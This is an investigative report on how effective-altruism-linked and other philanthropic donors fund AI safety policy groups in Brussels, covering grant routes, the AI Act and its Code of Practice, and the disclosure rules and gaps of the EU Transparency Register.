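# Scrutiny of the Philanthropic Funding Behind AI Safety Policy Groups in Brussels

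## The groups, their donors and the rules they wanted

Since 2021 a handful of non-profit groups have worked in Brussels to bring the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models under European Union law. Much of their money comes from a few people who made fortunes in software or cryptocurrency. Some of those people also finance effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with strong views about the dangers of AI. The groups describe themselves as independent, but critics say a few private donors have unusual influence over European lawmaking.

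### Effective altruism and its interest in AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In an October 2026 guide, the news agency AFP traces the idea to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone willing to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make larger sacrifices to save strangers abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. GiveWell, which assesses charities by the good they do, started in 2007. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can to persuade people to give at least a tenth of their income to fight global poverty.

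EA began as a movement about poverty, and its concern with AI grew out of how its donors compare causes. They tend to look at scale (how many individuals a problem affects, and how badly), neglect (how little money it already attracts) and how much difference more money would make. Many also accept longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions today. On that view, human extinction would be far worse than a disaster that killed almost everybody, because it would also prevent every later life, so even a small chance of it can outrank a certain but smaller harm. AI safety also looked neglected, at least until recently. The case is weakest on what more money can achieve, because nobody can observe a fall in the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Coefficient Giving (2025), a major funder of AI safety, accepts that formal cost-effectiveness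 estimates help less with such goals and that it relies more on judgement.

The same funder has a second argument, which does not depend on the far future. It argues that the market will spend too little on safety because AI companies collect the rewards of faster progress at once, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people. AFP also points to a social cause, the overlap between EA and rationalism, an online community whose central figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was already arguing in the 2000s that a machine far cleverer than people might kill everyone. But Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP for *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI.

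The association with EA became a liability in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of EA and had said he went into finance to make a fortune to give away. In 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. According to AFP, the movement had grown steadily until 2022 and then suffered several bad years. Policy groups with EA donors now faced questions about where such money came from, and suspicion that a donor's talk of saving the world might be a cover for something else. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has since accused organisations tied to EA of forming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI regulation.

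### The donors

Open Philanthropy, the best-known of the donors, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across many causes. It says it has supported AI safety since 2015.

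Before the EU had proposed any AI law, Open Philanthropy was unsure whether stricter European rules would make AI safer. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a post that lists grants up to 2020, explains that the organisation cared most about "transformative AI", software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. In the post, Open Philanthropy left open whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe or raise it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards. It noted that it often put a goal aside when it was unsure whether the goal would turn out good or bad. This early position does not show what the organisation wanted from its later grants.

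Four other donors matter to the Brussels groups. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to donors after a changing panel of assessors judges the applications. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a very large gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. Elon Musk provided seed money for the institute's first research grants, according to its *Finances* page. Steven Schuurman, a Dutch technology entrepreneur, backed the Centre for Future Generations through his Dreamery Foundation.

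Of these four, Tallinn has the clearest tie to EA. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists repeated grants from him to the Centre for Effective Altruism and to funds that the movement runs. A gift to an AI group does not by itself show that Buterin, Musk or Schuurman belongs in the same category. The term "EA-linked group" means a group that gets a substantial share of its money from EA-aligned donors, whatever its staff believe.

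### What was at stake in the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI by use, banning a few practices, putting heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and leaving most other software alone. That design had no obvious place for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can serve many uses and include the models behind chatbots. Member states and the European Parliament added separate duties for their providers during the negotiations, which ended in a political deal in December 2023.

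The Act came into force in August 2024. Every GPAI provider must document its model, inform the companies that build products on it, and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because those models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls "systemic risk". These providers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

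The AI Act leaves many details open, such as how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, supplies such details by telling GPAI providers how they can meet their duties. Independent experts led the drafting through working groups, overseen by the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises GPAI models. Advocates and companies could both take part, but the companies also had their own workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, for its report *Coded for Privileged Access*, that one could see this as a compromise, since the Act had not required the drafters to include civil society at all.

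Opponents of the rules kept up strong pressure to the end. The week EU officials showed AI companies the final draft, more than 45 business leaders asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). The GPAI duties still took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

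### Five groups in Brussels

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, lobbies and makes grants, and has offices in Brussels, London, Washington and California. It began its Brussels work in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread from January 2022, Brakel and Uuk named a stronger AI Act and a treaty on autonomous weapons as the priorities of their then two-person team. They concentrated on the Act because it was the first AI law from any major regulator and could set the direction for others.

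FLI's link to EA is disputed. The Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* states that it is not affiliated with the movement or with longtermism. However, Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder, gave it grants each year from 2015 to 2018, and Tallinn, a past donor, has sat on its board since the beginning. Brakel and Uuk also held their thread on a discussion forum for effective altruists and advertised a vacancy there, though this shows little more than where FLI looked for recruits in 2022. The institute is now funded mainly by Buterin's gift. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports him as saying that the donation does not mean he agrees with FLI's current political stance.

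The Future Society started in 2014 as an incubator at the Harvard Kennedy School and has advised EU policymakers since 2018, according to its profile on InfluenceWatch, a conservative American website about non-profits. The Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, neither of them an EA funder, have supported it. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund has also recommended money for it from Tallinn every year from 2022 to 2026, and from Moskovitz in 2026. Most of the 2023 sum came from FLI, another of the five groups.

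SaferAI specialises in risk management. It rates AI companies on their safety practices, helps to write technical standards and contributed to the Code of Practice. It also works for industry. According to *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), written by its founder, SaferAI co-wrote the risk framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. SaferAI received money from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds of 2022, 2024 and 2025. It is hard to tell what share of its budget this makes up, because SaferAI has not published a full list of funders. On the grantmaking platform Manifund, it disclosed only that it has several institutional and private backers from the wider AI safety field.

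Pour Demain is a think tank with a programme on GPAI. Farrell, who helps lead its EU work, previously worked on the AI Act in a European Parliament committee secretariat, according to his Tech Policy Press profile. Pour Demain has one recorded grant from Tallinn, an EA-linked funder, in 2024. Calling the group itself EA-linked would require evidence about the rest of its income.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) dates from 2021, has had its headquarters in Brussels since 2023 and employs or hosts nearly 30 experts. Unlike the others, it also covers biotechnology, neurotechnology and technologies for cooling the climate. On AI, its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the most prominence to a proposal for a "CERN for AI", a European public research body modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CFG also tracks how the EU enforces its digital laws, including the AI Act.

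The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) received its core funding from Schuurman's Dreamery Foundation and the Tanka Foundation, with further general support from the Powoki Foundation. This money has no documented EA source, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds from 2022 to 2026 contain no grant to CFG. CFG's tie to EA is through donors to individual programmes. Its *Funding principles* list Giving What We Can USA among them, along with ACX Grants, which the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander runs.

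### Two camps of advocates

Both companies and non-commercial advocates have opposed these groups. The non-commercial advocates who worked on the AI Act fall into two camps, and much of the criticism of EA money comes from among them.

One camp concentrates on catastrophic risk. Its members want duties on the developers of the most powerful models because they fear that such models could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. The five groups broadly belong to this camp, although CFG's wider programme makes it an awkward fit. The other camp concentrates on fundamental rights and on AI that people already encounter, such as face recognition in public places, AI used in border controls, and software that decides who gets a benefit or a job interview. Its best-known member is European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations.

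Rights advocates often object that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from these harms, and that this suits AI companies, who would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than a product on the market. The Code of Practice gives some support to this objection. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The list omits discrimination, even though the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. SaferAI considered the Code a success. Its managing director, Henry Papadatos, argued in AI Frontiers in July 2025 that the Code would push developers towards measurably safer practices.

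Brakel and Uuk answered the charge of distraction by arguing that a bias in a general-purpose model can pass into every product that other companies build on it. People who care about discrimination therefore have their own reason to want duties on the model's developer. This is a fair argument for having rules on models, but it does less for someone concerned about a police force's use of a narrow face-recognition system, which GPAI duties do not cover. FLI also backed EDRi's joint statement on the Act in 2021.

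The rights camp also depends on large foundations. Its main pooled fund, the European AI & Society Fund, collected €10 million in 18 months, according to its announcement *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. An earlier announcement, *Over €5 million raised to ensure AI benefits everyone*, listed the Ford Foundation, Open Society Foundations, Luminate and Stiftung Mercator among the contributors. The fund presents this money as a counterweight to corporate lobbying and government interests, and the catastrophic-risk groups justify their own funding in a similar way. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a grant from Tallinn to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which belongs to the rights camp.

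## How donors' money reaches the Brussels groups

Money from these donors reaches Brussels by at least six routes, some of which are far easier for an outsider to follow than others. A grant may be listed online with its date, amount and purpose, or it may pass through a charity or company whose name doesn't identify the person behind it.

### Direct grants

In the simplest case, a donor's organisation pays a group and publishes the grant. Open Philanthropy kept a public database with the title, recipient, field, amount and date of each grant, though it left some amounts blank. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists grants that Open Philanthropy recommended and adds a sentence or two about their purpose. For example, Good Ventures' *Training for Good* (2025) describes support for two rounds of a European fellowship.

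The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a single table of the grants it has recommended since 2019. Each row lists the donor, the organization funded, the charity that receives the money, the amount and the purpose, which is nearly always general support. The Future of Life Institute publishes less about its grants. Its entries for single grants, such as *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)*, may include the amount, but its *2025 Grants* covers only some of that year's awards and gives no amounts.

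The table below shows grants on these lists made to the five groups and to European AI policy fellowships since the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021.

| Funder | Recipient | Date and amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Talos Network | After July 2024: $1,493,840 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | Training for Good | January 2025: $461,069 | EU Tech Policy Fellowship and operating costs |
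| Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | The Future Society | 2022: $84,000; 2023: $11,000; 2024: $97,000; 2025: $336,000; 2026: $192,000 | General support |
| Moskovitz, through the same fund | The Future Society | 2026: $277,000 | General support |
| FLI, through the same fund | The Future Society | 2023: $365,000 | General support |
| Tallinn, through the same fund | SaferAI | 2022: $214,000; 2024: $95,000; 2025: $311,000 | General support |
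| Tallinn, through the same fund | Pour Demain | 2024: $70,000 | General support |
| Tallinn, through the same fund | Talos Network | 2024: $123,000 | General support |
| Future of Life Institute | Talos Fellowship | 2025: no amount published | Launching careers in European AI policy |

Two of these figures include matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the group raises money elsewhere. The pledges make up $150,000 of The Future Society's 2026 figure and $111,000 of SaferAI's 2025 figure.

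FLI does not appear as a recipient because its grants from these funders are older. Open Philanthropy gave FLI $626,000 in four general support grants from 2017 to 2020, though Open Philanthropy's own post on AI governance shows that support ending two years earlier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $640,000 for FLI in 2019 and 2020.

Searches of Open Philanthropy's grants found none for the Centre for Future Generations, The Future Society, SaferAI or Pour Demain. This is only weak evidence that it didn't fund them, because a grant can appear under an intermediary's name. When Open Philanthropy gave more than $23 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, for instance, the formal recipient was the Effective Ventures Foundation. Moskovitz's 2026 money for The Future Society came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so someone who checked only his main grantmaker's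 database could easily miss it.

### Donor-advised funds

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor pays money in and later recommends grants, which the charity makes in its own name. Donors like these accounts because they can claim the tax deduction immediately and choose recipients later. However, outsiders may see only the charity's name, not the donor's.

In the table of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), many rows for 2019 and 2020 give the source only as "SFF DAF", where DAF stands for "donor-advised fund". That account supplied $253,000 for FLI and $37,000 for The Future Society, and the table does not show who had paid into it. Every row since 2021 has named a donor, so this fund has become much easier to follow.

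The route may matter more in future. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a blogger who has assessed applications for the fund three times, pointed out in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have a lot of money to give away, some of it through donor-advised funds. If some of it went to a Brussels group, the group could truthfully name a charity as its funder even though the money came from an employee of a company that the AI Act regulates. None of the grants in the table shows this happening, but this route would make it hard to see.

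### Regranting

Some funders pass on money that other people gave them. For example, FLI is the named funder of its 2023 grant to The Future Society, but much of that money presumably came from Buterin's gift to FLI.

Donors' money can pass through more than one intermediary. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants, many of them to individuals, on behalf of donors in the EA movement. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reported that it had received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so his money went through two intermediaries before reaching its final recipients. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund paid 327 grantees about $12 million. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that 52 of them, with grants worth $1.41 million, asked the fund not to publish a report on their grant. They may have had good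 personal reasons, and nothing suggests that any of them worked on EU policy, but an outsider could not find out if they did.

Regranted money also reaches public bodies. Open Philanthropy gave €720,000 to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, for a project with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to develop policies that could reduce existential risks from AI. Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs who promise to give away part of their wealth, granted $200,000 to Apart Research, an AI safety group. The money pays a team working on behalf of the EU's AI Office to test AI models for manipulation. Founders Pledge wanted the Office to have usable measurements before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. This is technical help, not lobbying, but it means a regulator is relying on tests that private donors chose to fund.

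### One very large gift

FLI's contributions rose from about $480,000 in 2020 to $670.5 million in 2021, the year of Buterin's gift, according to the US tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. A gift of this size frees a group from yearly fundraising. It also leaves the donor with little influence afterwards, since Buterin cannot threaten to withhold money he has already given. This makes it easier to believe him when he distances himself from FLI's politics.

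Most of the money soon left the Future of Life Institute. In 2022 the institute gave $372.7 million to other charitable organisations and lost about $90 million on the sale of assets. By the end of that year, its net assets were down to $11.6 million.

The funding since then is harder to trace. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements*, available through the German parliament's lobby register, show $21.1 million in donations for 2024. Almost all of it arrived as investments instead of cash, and the statements do not identify the donors. FLI began that year with net assets of only $1.2 million and spent $17.4 million, including $7.3 million in grants to others. If Buterin's gift still pays for most of FLI's work, the money must be coming back from outside FLI, probably from the charities it endowed in 2022. Tax filings give some support to this idea, as they show that related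 organisations paid FLI's president, Max Tegmark, $457,840 in 2024, while FLI itself paid him nothing.

### Private companies and family foundations

Donors can also give through their own company or foundation. Sometimes the person is easy to identify, as with Schuurman and the Dreamery Foundation. But the Brussels groups have also declared contributions from DALHAP Investments, the Laidir Foundation and the Lightcone Foundation, whose names are much less informative.

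Searches for both names found no filing, website or grant list that identifies who owns DALHAP Investments or who set up the Laidir Foundation, so neither donor can yet be classed as EA-aligned or as unconnected to EA.

Kindora, a website that produces automated summaries of tax filings, reports that FLI established the Lightcone Foundation with a grant of about $162.6 million. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, which is hard to believe because FLI had total assets of only $6.3 million at the end of 2024. The amount would fit 2022, when FLI gave away hundreds of millions. If FLI did make the grant, a group that declares the Lightcone Foundation as a contributor is probably receiving money that began as Buterin's gift. This link is only likely until someone checks the original filing. Lightcone Infrastructure, which often appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table, has a similar name,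 but that does not show that the two are connected.

### Stipends for fellows

Donors also pay for people to start careers in European AI policy. Good Ventures says the seven-month EU Tech Policy Fellowship aims to launch careers focused on emerging technologies. The Talos Fellowship does similar work and, according to the Future of Life Institute, offers fellows employment as well as support.

The public grant entries list how much money the organiser received, but not who the fellows were, what each one earned or where they worked. Some fellows go to policy institutions.

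In the table above, the fellowship organisers received $2.08 million, not counting FLI's unpublished grant. The Future Society, SaferAI and Pour Demain received $2.05 million between them. Counting only grants to think tanks would therefore miss about half of the visible money.

### What the donors wanted and what they control

Open Philanthropy explained its choices in the same post that expressed doubts about tighter regulation. It wanted research into how AI might develop and which policies would help, and advocacy for the few goals it had become confident about. It also paid to train capable people and to give better advice to governments and companies. It had no concrete list of goals because its views were still changing quickly. Grantees did not have to share its interest in transformative AI, as long as their work seemed likely to help.

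Open Philanthropy was more willing to accept failure than harm. In its example, a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 40 units. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm lowers the expected value to 20. This reasoning tends to favour training people over campaigning for a particular clause in a law, since the clause might turn out to be a mistake. The European record is consistent with this, as all the Open Philanthropy grants in the table went to organisations that train people.

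Open Philanthropy's post also presents, as an inspiring example, a case in which philanthropy helped to change the law. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations helped to pay for a report on the nuclear weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. Carnegie's president arranged for the people who wrote it to brief the American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the report, then helped to draft the law under which the United States paid to dismantle thousands of warheads. A critic could say that the foundations bought access to senators, and probably would if the cause had been less popular.

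A donor's control over how a grant is used depends on the type of grant. A project grant pays for a described activity, so the donor has a say in the subject. General support lets the group spend the money as it likes, and the donor's influence comes from choosing the recipient and deciding whether to give again. Open Philanthropy once gave the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, $2.5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, whose earlier work on technology and security it had admired. A donor who picks someone with similar priorities has little need to give instructions. According to the grant-search website Granted AI, Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, offers both project grants for AI governance research and general support for established organisations with a record of reducing catastrophic risks.

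General support does not remove the pressure to please funders, because grants can change from year to year. SaferAI got nothing from Tallinn in 2023 or 2026, and The Future Society's grants have varied. Mowshowitz argues that people who must keep justifying their work to funders end up distorting it. He prefers unconditional gifts, and says that the anonymous donors who support his own writing never try to influence it. That may be true, but readers cannot check it without knowing who the donors are.

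Tallinn leaves much of the selection to others. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), each assessor estimates how useful additional money would be to each applicant. Tallinn decides how much to trust each assessor, software turns these judgements into proposed amounts, and he can then make final adjustments. Twelve assessors took part in 2025, three of them anonymously.

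The results for Brussels depended on very few assessors. The six in the main group recommended nothing for either The Future Society or SaferAI. Three assessors in the "Freedom Track", a smaller panel for applications related to freedom, accounted for all of The Future Society's $336,000 and for $307,000 of SaferAI's $311,000. They were Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and one of the anonymous assessors. In 2024 Tallinn had also given Mowshowitz an unconditional gift of $200,000, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists publicly. There is no sign that the gift affected any recommendation. Still, Tallinn knows his assessors, and they had little time. Mowshowitz admits that he could not seriously investigate every promising applicant.

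### How the rights groups get their money

Much of this is ordinary practice among non-profits. The European AI & Society Fund, which the Network of European Foundations hosts, also passes on money from other funders. The Ford Foundation (2025) approved $450,000 of core support over three years, the MacArthur Foundation gives flexible support, and Luminate gave a further $1 million, according to the fund's *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work*. An advocacy group with a grant from the fund can name the fund as its supporter, so readers have to check who finances the fund to find the original donors. Personal fortunes also finance philanthropy outside EA. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, set up Luminate, and the financier George Soros created Open Society Foundations.

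Like donors on the other side, the rights camp's funders have policy goals and choose groups that share them. The European AI & Society Fund argues that a few powerful corporations have captured the direction of AI, and it wants to change that. For its *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society*, it commissioned the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law to advise funders on where to spend money on enforcing the AI Act. The centre advocates in the same field, so its advice is unlikely to be disinterested.

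The European AI & Society Fund's *Grantee Database* lists grant amounts and terms, such as €105,000 over two years for the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties group. The fund's *New grantees start work to put social justice at the heart* reports that it chose 10 of 61 applicants in an open call for work on the AI Act. Those grants were worth at most €60,000 each, much less than SaferAI's 2025 award. In the fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*, a grantee praises its grant as structured to protect its independence. Praise in a funder's own announcement is not strong evidence of independence, and neither would be a similar statement from an EA-linked group.

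The clearest difference is that the EA-linked money comes from few people, whose funding often overlaps. The rights fund's €10 million came from 18 partners. Tallinn supports The Future Society, SaferAI, Pour Demain and Talos, and he sits on the board of FLI, which has funded two of the four. In 2025 he was the only donor in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round that recommended $34.3 million in grants worldwide. Less than 2% of that went to The Future Society and SaferAI, the only two of the five Brussels groups to receive anything.

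## What the EU Transparency Register requires and what the groups declared

The EU Transparency Register is the public database in which organisations that lobby the EU institutions describe themselves, their staff and their finances. It complements grant databases, which show what donors report paying out, by covering the recipients. The European Parliament and the European Commission created it in 2011, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, joined in 2021.

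### Who has to register

The three institutions set the current rules in the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). Its definition of lobbying covers anything an organisation does to influence EU policy, including meetings with officials, answers to consultations, open letters, position papers and research. A think tank that publishes a paper to try to change the AI Act is therefore lobbying.

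The agreement exempts spontaneous meetings, answers to a direct and specific request for facts or expertise, and submissions made under a contract with one of the institutions. These exemptions could cover many contacts in AI policy, where officials often need technical help. For example, an expert doesn't have to register to answer an official's question about testing models. If the Apart Research team that Founders Pledge supports works for the AI Office under a contract with the Commission, its reports to the Office are also exempt.

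No EU law obliges a group to join the Transparency Register. The agreement on the Register calls it mandatory in its title but binds only the EU institutions, each of which decides what kinds of access to refuse to those who haven't registered. The Parliament requires lobbyists to register before they can get a long-term pass, speak at a committee hearing or, since July 2023, co-host an event on its premises. The Commission requires registration for organisations in its expert groups, and for meetings with commissioners, their personal staff and the heads of its departments.

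For years these rules left out most officials. In a 2024 report on the Register, the European Court of Auditors noted that none of the three institutions required lobbyists to register before meeting staff below the level of director-general. The Commission has since tightened its rules, and more than 1,400 of its officials may now meet only registered lobbyists and must publish the meetings, according to *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026), an article for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU. The change helped to bring in 4,112 new organisations in 2025, and by April 2026 the Register had 17,269 entries.

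Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) may still meet unregistered lobbyists, though they have had to publish their scheduled meetings since November 2023. But a group that wants to meet a manager in the AI Office must now be on the register.

### Two ways of reporting money

Until 2021 every registrant estimated what it spent on lobbying. Since 20 September 2021 the financial information a registrant declares has depended on whose interests it represents. A company or trade association that promotes its own interests, or those of its members, still reports its estimated annual lobbying costs as a band, such as €400,000 to €499,999. A consultancy declares its revenue from each client.

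An organisation that represents no commercial interests doesn't have to report lobbying costs. Instead, it must report its total budget for the last closed financial year and its main types of funding. It must also name each contributor that gave more than 10% of that budget and more than €10,000, and state the amount.

This makes the two kinds of entry very hard to compare. Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, a database run by Transparency International EU, carries a warning that a non-commercial registrant reports its worldwide budget, of which only a fraction goes on EU lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the watchdogs that run the LobbyFacts database, want all registrants to publish their lobbying costs again. But the split also gives the public information it would not otherwise have, because a non-profit that registers as non-commercial has to name its largest donors,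 while a company need not explain in its entry where its money comes from.

Whether the 10% rule requires a group to name a donor depends on the size of the group's budget. An organisation with a budget of €500,000 must name a donor who gives €60,000, but one with a budget of €2 million need not. A group with eleven equal donors need not name any of them. The rule is good at exposing dependence on one or two funders, which is the main concern about the EA-linked groups, but poor at exposing a funder who gives modest sums to many groups in a small field. Tallinn's grants of $84,000 to The Future Society in 2022 and $97,000 in 2024 would both fall under the threshold for a budget of €2 million.

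The 2021 agreement also requires only the name of the contributor that made the payment, not the people behind it, so naming a donor-advised fund or a regranting charity can satisfy the rule. Read literally, the threshold applies to each contribution separately, so one person could give through two foundations and stay below it with both.

At least one Brussels think tank voluntarily goes further. Friends of Europe's *List of Partners in 2025* (2026) follows a policy of naming the "ultimate funder" of its projects even when the money came through an intermediary. The list includes Google and the Chinese mission to the EU, each in the €101,000 to €250,000 band. It leaves out membership fees, but it shows that an organisation can publish its ultimate funders, including ones that some readers will dislike.

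Registrants also choose their own category, which is probably the largest loophole. The European Court of Auditors examined 3,529 registrants that described themselves as non-governmental organisations (NGOs), networks or similar bodies. About a third, 1,207, had declared that they represented only their own interests or those of their members, and so disclosed nothing about their funders. Some of these declarations will be correct, since an association funded by subscriptions does represent its members. But the auditors saw a risk that groups with outside funding could use the category to avoid naming their funders, and they found no evidence of systematic checks on entries older than the 2021 agreement.

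### Checks and sanctions

A joint secretariat staffed by the three institutions runs the Register. In 2022 it had the equivalent of ten full-time staff for more than 12,000 entries. Between 2019 and 2022 it checked about a third of the entries each year and removed an average of 990 registrants a year, nearly all for failing those checks or not updating their information. The auditors counted only six removals that followed a complaint and an investigation, and the secretariat barred the lobbyist from registering again in only one of those cases.

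The main penalty is removal from the register. The secretariat can also ban a removed group from registering again for 20 working days to two years, and can publish the measure. It can't impose fines, because the register rests on an agreement between EU institutions rather than a law. Germany's lobbying law allows fines of up to €50,000 for intentional violations.

Anyone with supporting evidence may complain about an entry within a year of the alleged breach, and the registrant then has 20 working days to reply. If the complaint is mainly about inaccurate or incomplete information, and the registrant corrects it in that time, the secretariat must close the case. A group that had left out a major donor could therefore avoid a penalty by adding the name. This is lenient, but it does make the missing information public, which is the purpose of the Register. The secretariat's record is more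 concerning. The European Court of Auditors' *Lobbying lawmakers EU audit reveals transparency blind spots* reports that the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies, found maladministration because the secretariat had failed to carry out meaningful investigations.

A complaint about MCC Brussels, a think tank with ties to Hungary's former prime minister Viktor Orbán, shows how the procedure works. MCC Brussels is not an AI safety group, but the dispute was about a non-profit's funding. MCC Brussels had held events since November 2022 and joined the Register in January 2024. Both then and a year later, it ticked a box for newly formed organisations that have not yet closed a financial year, so it published neither a budget nor a funder. Registrants may use that status for at most 24 months. In the complaint, reproduced in *CEO submits official complaint against Orban thinktank's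 lobbying secrecy* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory argued that Belgian company records showed closed financial years and that the box was plainly the wrong one.

MCC Brussels replies that the 24 months had not yet run out, that it had no audited accounts at the time, and that the secretariat accepted this in a letter of June 2025. MCC Brussels then declared a budget of €6,367,461 for 2024, all from the Hungarian foundation Mathias Corvinus Collegium. The figures appeared four months after the investigation began, according to The Brussels Times' *Orbán-linked Brussels think tank loses access to EU institutions*. It is hard to tell whether the complaint forced MCC Brussels to file them or it would have done so then anyway.

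The secretariat suspended MCC Brussels on 12 June 2026, but for a different reason. Under the "single registration principle", an organisation with branches in several countries should have one entry for all of them, and the secretariat wanted MCC Brussels to share an entry with the Hungarian foundation. The Hungarian investigative outlet Átlátszó, in *MCC's Brussels branch concealed the ultimate beneficial owners in its UBO declaration*, also reports that the finances were in order and that the suspension rested on this principle. MCC Brussels objects that it is a separate legal entity and lobbies independently, and it points to twelve branches of the conservation group WWF that have their own entries. The argument has some basis, since the Register's guidance lets affiliates register separately if they lobby independently.

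The suspension, which came sixteen months after the complaint, keeps MCC Brussels out of the Commission's expert groups and the Parliament's committee hearings. A similar complaint about an AI group would probably lead to a corrected entry at most, and the correction would need to name only the immediate payer.

### The Future Society's entry for 2023

The Future Society, on the Register since 2018, declared that it represents no commercial interests. Its entry, as archived by LobbyFacts in September 2024, lists a total budget of €1,990,992 for 2023 and five contributors.

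| Contributor | Amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 37.7% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 18.9% |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18.3% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 13.8% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 7.8% |
| **Total** | **€1,921,000** | **96.5%** |

The disclosure threshold for a budget of this size was about €199,000, so The Future Society was not required to name the McGovern Foundation but did so anyway.

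The Future Society's entry lists neither Open Philanthropy nor Tallinn, whose $11,000 for 2023 was far too small to require a mention. DALHAP Investments, the Laidir Foundation and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation together supplied 70% of the budget, but the entry names no individual donors behind them. The entry alone therefore doesn't show whether the group got a substantial share of its 2023 income from EA-aligned donors.

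The Silicon Valley Community Foundation is a Californian charity that hosts donor-advised funds for many clients. Acknowledgements in several scientific papers show that Open Philanthropy has paid some of its grants from one such fund. Open Philanthropy is therefore a possible source of the €377,000, but so is anyone else with an account at the foundation, and Open Philanthropy's own database lists no grant to The Future Society. This evidence does not justify attributing the money to Open Philanthropy.

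The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table records FLI's 2023 grant to The Future Society as $365,000, but the Register entry lists it as €365,000. At that year's exchange rate, $365,000 was worth about €340,000. The simplest explanation is that The Future Society, an American charity, copied dollar amounts without converting them to euros. If it did so throughout, its real budget was about 7% smaller than the entry suggests, though each contributor's share stays the same. If this was a mistake, it was a small one, but it went unnoticed in an entry that the secretariat was supposed to monitor.

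The Future Society's sponsorship income is also hard to reconcile with its register entry. According to a note on its finances, sponsors including foundations, law firms, companies and intergovernmental bodies help pay for its annual conference, the Athens Roundtable. Each package is worth about 1% of the budget, and together they make up 10% to 12.5% of yearly revenue. Yet the five contributors named in the entry account for all but 3.5% of the budget. Perhaps revenue exceeded the budget that year, one of the five was also a sponsor, or the note describes a different year. The entry lists none of the companies and law firms because their packages, at about €20,000 each, are well below the threshold.

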